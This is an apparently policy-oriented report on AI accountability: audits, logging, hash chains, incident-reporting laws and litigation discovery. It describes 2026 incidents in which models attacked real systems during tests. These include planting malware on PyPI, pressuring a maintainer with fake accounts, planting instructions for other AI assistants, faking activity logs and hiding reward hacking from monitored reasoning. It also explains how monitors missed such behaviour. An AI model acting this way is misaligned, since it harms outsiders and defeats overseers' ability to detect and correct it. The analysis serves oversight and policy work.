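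At present, an auditor can establish only whether a company kept the promises in its own framework, which may have been modest. With a common baseline standard, the auditor could also find those promises inadequate, and readers could compare audits of different companies.

These are still recommendations, but Newsom has already signed two laws that could supply the auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to put both into effect quickly.

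Evaluators who are both independent and expert may be hard to find. When the European Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and developers have already hired many of the experienced ones to test their models before release. A strict rule on independence could exclude the people best able to spot a weak test, while a lax one would let companies' own contractors judge them. The second danger is more pressing under the Accord, because the companies hire the auditors themselves.

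### Does confidentiality buy candor?

Supporters of confidential files argue that companies will tell a regulator things they would not tell the public. A developer can describe a weakness in its monitoring without helping attackers exploit it, and can disclose its training methods without revealing them to competitors. The required contents of the file partly support this argument. For example, Annex XI requires the architecture and training compute, which OpenAI left out of its public report on GPT-4.

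Skeptics argue that an office without enough staff will only collect companies' descriptions of themselves. Christoph warns that the European system could end in box-ticking. Secrecy makes this worse because unpaid outsiders cannot check the files. If OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.3-Codex had appeared only in a technical file, the Midas Project could not have challenged them, leaving a few dozen officials to notice the problem.

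The supporters are probably right that confidentiality gets regulators more detail, but less right that it gets them more candor. A company will enter its parameter count in a confidential form because the form has a field for it and a false answer could be expensive. It is much less likely to volunteer that its own testers doubted a result, because even if the file is kept from the public, the regulator can fine the company and an American court could demand the company's own copy.

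The skeptics' objection is strongest if the AI Office reads only the files of companies it already suspects. A small office could deter false statements more widely by selecting a few files at random each year and tracing them to the source records. Suppose it audited three of 30 providers a year and each audit had an even chance of exposing a serious falsehood. A company with €10 billion in turnover would then face a 5 percent yearly risk of a fine of up to €300 million, or an expected cost of up to €15 million. That is far more than the cost of keeping an honest file. But such audits would work only if the original transcripts still existed, and Annex XI does not require a provider to keep them.

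## Logs and transcripts of what models did

A transcript lets an auditor check a test score against the answers behind it, and lets an investigator follow a model's actions in order after an accident. In 2026, investigators used transcripts to work out how one model had attacked a stranger's software project and how others had misused government websites. System cards and safety frameworks are little help in such investigations because companies write them before the events.

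### What a useful log entry contains

A log entry records one step of a model's work, such as an answer or an attempt to open a web page. It needs seven pieces of information to be useful as evidence.

| Field | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Time | The order of events, and whether staff could have stepped in |
| Exact model version | Whether the company had tested the model that caused the harm |
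| Input | What instructions and information the model had at that moment |
| Output | What the model answered, including any written reasoning |
| Tool call and its result | What the model did through other programs, such as a web browser |
| Permission | Whether anyone had authorized the action |
| Responsible person | Who started the run and can answer questions about it |

A model's input changes during a long task, so recording it once is not enough. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary, a process called compaction. The model then works from the summary, and a log that contains only the instructions an engineer typed at the start won't show what information the model had when it went wrong. A good log keeps both the full history and every summary.

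The record of permissions often matters most for deciding who was at fault. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other incidents, which Anthropic analyzed in September, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The web traffic might look much the same in both cases, so an investigator needs to know who had allowed what to determine whether the access was deliberate or a mistake.

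Records form an audit trail when they share identifiers. Each run gets a number, and staff attach the same number to the form that approved the test, to any alert from a monitoring program and to their messages about what to do next. Suppose a website's owner complains about a break-in that happened at 14:09 on 3 March. An investigator searches the company's network records for connections to that site and finds the run number. She can then look up the model's version and instructions, the engineer who started the run and the manager who approved internet access. She also finds an alert from 14:11, which an employee closed without comment at 14:40. The alert is evidence of what the company knew, which she could not have learned from the transcript alone.

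### Which logs the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include many systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help officials decide asylum claims. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its daily use.

The Act mostly lets providers choose which fields to log. But systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

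Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organization using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so these duties will not apply before December 2027.

Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. In August 2026, Anthropic found overlooked transcripts showing that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months might never have discovered the break-in.

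The Act's logging rules hardly affect work inside a laboratory. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a general-purpose model is not by itself a high-risk system. The documentation rules for general-purpose models cover descriptions of tests and a few sample answers, but not full transcripts.

The California, New York and Illinois laws leave a similar gap. They do not expressly require a developer to keep complete logs of its own training, testing and internal use, so the developer may generally delete those logs unless it expects a lawsuit.

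That is a serious omission, because several of the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during tests, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Laboratories keep many logs for their own purposes, but a company that can lawfully delete a transcript may do so before anyone knows it matters.

### How to tell whether someone has changed a log

A company that controls its own log can edit it. Engineers can make edits detectable with a hash chain, which uses the same kind of short code that can identify a model's weights. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

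h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, i is the entry's position in the log, and the first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of an earlier hash. The table shows a three-entry log in which someone later changes the second entry to "model reads a local file". The three-character codes are made up, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the change |
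|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, test begins | 4c1 | 4c1 |
| 2 | 14:09, model connects to an outside website | b87 | d52 |
| 3 | 14:31, engineer stops the test | 09e | 6fa |

The text of entry 3 is unchanged, but its hash no longer matches because the calculation includes the hash of entry 2. In a log of a million entries, changing the second would alter all 999,998 hashes after it. Anyone who recalculates the chain and compares it with the stored hashes will find the first mismatch at the altered entry.

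However, the company can recalculate the chain too. It can replace b87 with d52 and 09e with 6fa, and the forged log will then pass every internal check. To prevent this, the company has to lodge a hash with an outsider, such as a regulator, before it has a reason to cheat. If the regulator received 09e at 15:00, a chain that ends in 6fa is evidence of tampering. Nobody can work out the log's contents from the hash, so lodging it reveals no secrets. The company can still rewrite anything logged since it last lodged a hash, which could be a full day's entries if it does so only at midnight.

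Hash chains also cannot reveal events that were never recorded, even if the hashes are deposited with an outside party. If the software never recorded the connection at 14:09, the other two entries would still form a valid chain. An investigator could discover the omission only from someone else's records, such as the website's server logs. Outside reviewers have found gaps in how laboratories monitor their own models, so a log with no suspicious entries is weak evidence that nothing happened. A hash also cannot restore a deleted log, although it can prove that the company once had one.

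### Why a small sample is not enough

A company may want to save money by keeping only a random sample of its logs. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten runs and the company keeps the logs of 1 percent of all runs. Each bad run's log has a 99 percent chance of being discarded, so the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the company would have to keep about 26 percent of its logs. Even then, it would probably lose most of the ten logs, possibly including the log of the worst run.

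Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in the British test. A 1 percent sample of runs would have had about a 9 percent chance of including at least one of those nine, and a 1 percent chance of including the most serious one.

Sampling also makes it harder to correct a bad search. Anthropic first looked for break-ins among roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After the overlooked transcripts revealed a fourth, the company widened its search to about 481 million, which it could do only because it had kept the transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents, which involved only seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious.

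Storage costs are a poor reason to delete text. Even if the average transcript took up a megabyte, or well over 100,000 words, all 481 million would fit on about 25 large hard drives.

If a company keeps only the runs that a monitoring program flags, it loses the evidence of whatever the program missed. In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed this incident because the model had written that it was working in a simulation, and the monitors treated the claim as true.

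### Reconstructing the July test

UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. During the test, the model targeted a real open-source software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The attack failed, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

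In its first report on the incident, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people. The transcript seemed to offer an innocent explanation, because the model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation with replays:

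1. They took the transcript up to the moment before the model submitted its malicious code and compacted it into a summary, as the original test software would have done.
2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Some versions had one such edit and others had as many as 16.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the results of its tool calls, based on the original transcript.
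4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four edits to the summary, on average, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

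These results make an honest misunderstanding much less convincing as an explanation. The researchers also found that the model often gave bad arguments for its claim about "personas". For example, it inferred from a file named CLAUDE.md that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses Claude might well have such a file. Every clearly invalid argument they identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning".

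The replays depended on a detailed log, because without the original tool results the simulator would have had little to base its answers on. The researchers also needed access to the same model, which they might not have had a few years later.

Replaying a situation shows what a model tends to do in it, but not what happened inside the model the first time. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They also could not establish why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, partly because they lacked information about its training. Anthropic had that information when it studied its own incidents, and it found examples of similarly biased reasoning in training transcripts but no single cause. An outside investigator would need training logs to check that conclusion.

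Another reason the case is unusually strong evidence is that AISI ran the test, so the record did not depend on the developer's cooperation. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. AISI was not neutral either, since it had chosen to leave the internet connection on. It is therefore also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organization that evaluates models and investigates incidents.

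### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases from the company's own work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

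In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and the Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic could trace the tip to a model because it had records of what the model did, but those records didn't help the police until somebody looked at them. AISI, by contrast, published its first report a week after its test ended. Faster detection would have helped, but a legal deadline for reporting incidents would not have if it started only when Anthropic discovered the tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program from August that checks for models that try to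 escape a test or unexpectedly gain internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It might not catch a model that submits the wrong form on a website it is allowed to visit.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. It did not name the organizations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Those are fair reasons, but readers cannot check Anthropic's judgment without the missing details. The company was more open about the PyPI incident in September, when it published the transcript so that others could examine the model's actions.

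### Written reasoning as a record

Many transcripts include the reasoning a model wrote before each action. Investigators can hardly do without this reasoning, but it may not accurately state the model's motive. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "crucial" to understanding the British incident but acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone could verify it.

In July, Anthropic announced that Claude had attacked real systems, apparently because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written. It had since shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the PyPI incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers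 told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google discovered that it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Google's figures on this, from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), concern a small training run that was not part of any released model.

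| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61 percent |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves | Up 26 percent |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Up from 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, even though the solutions contained more signs of them than before. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause, though one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write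 in their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is much better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If a model writes that it is about to deceive someone and then does so, the developer will have trouble calling the deception an accident. If the reasoning looks harmless, an investigator should still check the tool calls and their results, which other software records. The investigator also needs to know whether the developer ever penalized the model's reasoning during training, so it would be useful to record this in a technical file.

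Future models may leave less reasoning to read, or reasoning that is less reliable. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. A transcript will not include any reasoning that the model does not write down. AISI's researchers could still read and analyze written reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, so the technique has not removed this record altogether.

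### Keeping logs without keeping everyone's secrets

The main argument against keeping all logs is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company that stores those conversations for years exposes its users to hackers, curious employees and lawyers. European data protection law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But a court can order a company to preserve chats for a lawsuit, even if the company wants to delete them.

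Privacy is a weak reason to delete a laboratory's own test logs. Most contain little about customers, and they cover the period when a developer learns what its model can do. Some do contain personal information. In one incident in Anthropic's September analysis, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target and downloaded the company's user data in bulk. Investigators can usually handle such cases as AISI and Anthropic did, by redacting most copies and limiting access to the originals.

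Customers' conversations need a different rule. A company could keep the time, model version, tool calls and permissions for several years, after removing personal details, but delete the text within weeks unless a user complains or a monitor flags a danger. Deleting the text would not break a hash chain if the company built the chain from a separate hash of each entry's text and kept those hashes. A user who had saved an exact copy of a conversation could prove that it was genuine, because the copy would produce the same hash. To prevent anyone from identifying a short message by guessing, the company would have to include a long random number in each hash and give the user that number to check the copy.

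This compromise would work well when a model acted through a tool, such as by sending a file or making a payment, but badly when the model's words did the harm. If a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions over several months, times and version numbers would show almost nothing about what it had written, and the user might not have been well enough to save a copy.

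## Incident reports to governments

A company can misread, ignore or delete an alert in its own monitoring system without anyone outside finding out. A reporting duty requires the company to send a government a written account of certain events by a deadline. The government then holds a dated copy that the company cannot quietly revise. If the company's internal messages later contradict that copy, an investigator has evidence of a false statement.

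Before a company can report an incident to a government, someone there has to notice the event, tell a person with the authority to act, and decide whether it fits the law's definition. The last step is the hardest for outsiders to check. Under SB 53, a company that decides an event is not reportable does not have to record its reasons, so there may be no record of a wrong decision outside the company's own files.

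### What each law counts as an incident

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

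A model could therefore cause $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, and its developer might not have to report it. A report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law firm O'Melveny notes that members of the public can report incidents too. The California Legislature also allowed the state to accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, even if California receives no reports under it.

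The EU defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as one that leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" such incidents and possible corrective measures.

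The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list and calls for much more detail than California does, including the chain of events, the root cause and any related near misses. A signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and keep the underlying documents for at least five years.

New York's rewritten law follows California's approach but shortens the reporting deadline. Illinois will also collect incident reports, through its emergency agency. Neither state's law was in force when the 2026 incidents occurred.

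| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another safety authority | Anonymized yearly digest | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
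| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Same as the Act | Nothing automatically | Same as the Act |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the first major test of these rules. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

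| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline and preserve its storage |
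| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account, having already informed the European Commission |
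| 10 August | A California official says the attack was not reportable |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, publish theirs |

European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI recognized its models' involvement on 20 July, so it apparently met even the code's five-day deadline, assuming the code applied.

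A reporting deadline would come earlier if it ran from when anyone at the company first saw a warning sign. OpenAI had its first alert 14 days before the models broke into Hugging Face, and one of its teams had noticed related behavior about a month before that. A company can easily meet a deadline that runs from "discovery" if the people who notice a problem don't tell the people who would recognize it as an incident.

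OpenAI's (2026) first account, published on 21 July, mentioned none of the three early warnings. Its updates a week later also omitted them. Hugging Face released a 23-page report at the same time, and OpenAI was then under heavy pressure to disclose more, according to Fortune (2026). The public learned of the warnings on 26 August. An account written within a day or so of discovery will be incomplete, which is a good reason for the European code to require updates.

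### Why California received no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that AI companies do not have to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53.

Snow was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident, since nobody reported a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is more debatable. The statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In a report published 16 days after the hearing, METR and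 Redwood found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which could well count as deceiving the developer. The office could still answer that the faked logs did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law provides no way to measure that.

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September he was arguing that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, because he believed it would have covered the attack. The bill's text supports his view. It would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it, even if nobody had been hurt, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. Newsom's office replied to Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and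 needs".

In August, OpenAI also called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A similar attack would become reportable only if an amendment changed the definition of an incident, for example by adding unauthorized access to another organization's systems.

The high threshold also makes compliance hard to judge. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If almost nothing is reportable, a lack of reports to the state could mean that companies had no serious incidents or that they didn't report them.

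### What an investigator would ask

Someone trying to establish OpenAI's responsibility would need answers to five questions. OpenAI has published a lot of relevant information, but the law required very little of it.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Did the law require it? | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Full transcripts and network logs | No express duty to keep logs of internal tests | A detailed chronology with short excerpts |
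| Who knew, and when? | Alerts, on-call notes and staff messages | No | Dates and general descriptions of teams, without names or messages |
| Which safeguards were off? | The test's settings and the approval for them | No. California receives summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use, but not test settings | A general description |
| Were there warnings? | Incident tickets, with the reason for each decision to continue | No. The EU code asks for near misses, but only in a report on a serious incident | The early warnings, without the full reasons for continuing |
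| What changed afterwards? | A list of corrective measures, and evidence that staff carried them out | In the EU, the list, if the Act covers the incident. In California, only material changes to the safety framework | A list of measures |

The sequence of events is the best documented part. The agents' faked logs complicate it, but an investigator can compare them with records the agents did not control. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed they were investigating the same attack partly by matching details in their separate records. Hugging Face's records would have been valuable even if OpenAI had kept none.

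Who knew what is much harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the 5 July alert did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other, although a team had noticed such messages in May. The outside review cannot settle whether that was an honest failure of communication. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood examined only 26 June to 13 July, and agreed at OpenAI's request not to investigate how well the company's safeguards worked or how effectively it responded. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account for the question most relevant to blame. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and may learn more.

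The most useful missing record would explain why the advice on 27 June was not to stop the test. An investigator would want to know what the on-call staff had seen, whether they consulted anyone senior, and whether any rule defined when a test had to stop. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes suggest that the old rules left too much to individual judgment, but they do not show what the staff were thinking.

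It matters whether OpenAI deliberately switched a safeguard off or never extended it to the test. OpenAI deliberately ran the models without the filters that block hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. That is defensible if the test is well isolated. But the company also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight, but it still shows that OpenAI had a relevant kind of safeguard available before the attack.

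A broader reporting duty might have helped before the break-in, but only with a short deadline. If the 27 June alert had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the models were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, though a state office might not have done much with the report in the remaining 11 days. Requiring somebody senior at OpenAI to read about the problem and sign a description of it in June would probably have helped more.

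### The Commission's inquiry and models still in testing

OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The AI Office sent its first general requests in August, and by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

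In November the Commission sent further questions, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The summary does not mention who knew about the warnings. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month.

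The companies may be able to argue that the EU AI Act does not apply. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, reads this exclusion as covering work before any deployment, but finds it less clear how it applies to general-purpose models used inside a company.

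The argument is strongest for the model that caused most of the damage. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it was an internal research prototype the company had never intended to release. A model that never reaches the market may never come under the Act's duties for providers.

The argument for exclusion is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI can reply that it was testing Sol with different safeguards, but the Act's exclusion covers activity before a model is on the market, and OpenAI was already selling Sol. The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) does not exclude testing "in real world conditions". That argument seems less promising, since the phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep the models inside one.

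Timing is another obstacle to a fine, because the attack took place in July and the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment for a model still on sale. A misleading answer to a formal request in the autumn would also be a new breach, so both companies have reason to answer the inquiry carefully even if the Act did not cover the original tests.

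### Near misses and trivial reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and it can reveal the same weakness as a disaster. The events of May and June at OpenAI were near misses, and no law clearly required the company to report them.

The same problem arose when OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages, making about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had shown measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied. OpenAI did file a report, but outside researchers had found the activity first, and a duty that begins when the company notices an incident is of little use if the company doesn't notice. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behavior.

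The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would leave much of this gap open. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the bill on 23 July. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only for a short list of severe events, and only when they occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

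Developers run tests to provoke bad behavior, and a company that had to report every success would have a reason to test less. That is a good reason to exclude tests, but an exclusion based on where the effects occur would make more sense than one based on how the activity began. If a model attacks a real bank instead of a simulated one during a test, the bank's customers are at risk whatever the developer was trying to measure.

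The main argument against a low threshold is that officials could receive more trivial reports than they can handle. The problem could be large, since Anthropic's transcript review found only four serious incidents in millions of flagged transcripts. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of California's main decisions in carrying out SB 53, and argue that the state must also make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

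A reasonable compromise would be to have companies report near misses separately and less often. Companies would report promptly if a model gained unauthorized access to an outsider's systems or took control of the company's own. Every three months, they would send counts of lesser events, such as blocked attempts to reach the internet, with a few examples. In California, large developers could attach these counts to the regular risk summaries they must already send the state (described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Companies could still misclassify events, so they would also need to record which incidents they considered reporting but did not, and why.

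### The case for confidential reports

Publishing an incident report could help attackers if it describes a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Staff may also write more frankly if they don't expect their reports to become public. American aviation relies on this idea. Pilots can send confidential reports of dangerous mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

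The AI laws adopt only part of that arrangement. The AI Office can fine the companies that report to it, whereas NASA does not regulate the pilots who report to it. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this falls well short of a promise not to punish. Act legal doubts whether even the Commission's limited assurance will hold in practice.

Confidentiality also makes it hard to judge how well companies and regulators do their jobs. When the attack became public, KQED observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could tell how often models in development had gone rogue without the company disclosing it. In the wiki case, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not tell reporters when OpenAI had sent its incident report, so outsiders could not check whether the company had reported "without undue delay".

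Governments could keep the technical details secret and still publish the type of incident and a few dates: when it began, when staff first noticed it, when the company recognized its importance and when the company sent the report. Those dates would hardly help attackers. If OpenAI had been required to supply them for the Hugging Face attack, the public might have learned of the May and June warnings several weeks earlier.

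## Litigation: preserved evidence and discovery

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test did not need to stop, and no reporting law required them to write down why. If someone sued over the break-in that followed, the plaintiff's lawyers could ask for every message about that decision and question the people who sent them. Lawsuits have already exposed how some AI companies obtained books, what their leaders wrote in private and how they handled evidence. But only someone with a legal claim can use this power, and what the lawyers find may never become public.

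### From a foreseeable lawsuit to testimony under oath

Suppose an AI agent corrupts a hospital's drug records, a patient dies, and her family sues the developer in a US federal court. The developer's duty to preserve evidence can begin before the family files the suit. Once it begins, the developer's lawyers would normally tell staff to keep their messages, and engineers would switch off automatic deletion.

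The two sides often disagree about when the duty to preserve evidence began. The drafters' notes in EDRM's *Rule 37* tell judges to consider how far the company was on notice that litigation was likely and that the information would be relevant. OpenAI could hardly deny foreseeing a lawsuit after 20 July 2026, when it connected its tests to the attack on Hugging Face. But in late May, when a lawsuit may not have seemed likely, a team had already noticed agents exchanging messages. If a routine 30-day timer deleted staff messages about this in June, OpenAI would have a decent argument that it broke no preservation duty.

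Once the case starts, the lawyers confer on a plan for discovery, and the family can request documents. The federal rules, in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, allow requests for any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To assess proportionality, the judge considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A request for every message the company's staff ever sent would fail, but one for all messages about the agent's access to hospital databases in the two months before release would probably succeed.

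Disclosure templates can't match this, because whoever writes them has to guess in advance which facts will matter. The family's lawyers already know what went wrong and can work backwards from it. They can also obtain material staff wrote to get their work done, such as a tester's complaint that she needed another week. Such messages are usually dated, specific and written by someone who knew the facts, so they do well on several of the tests of a useful record.

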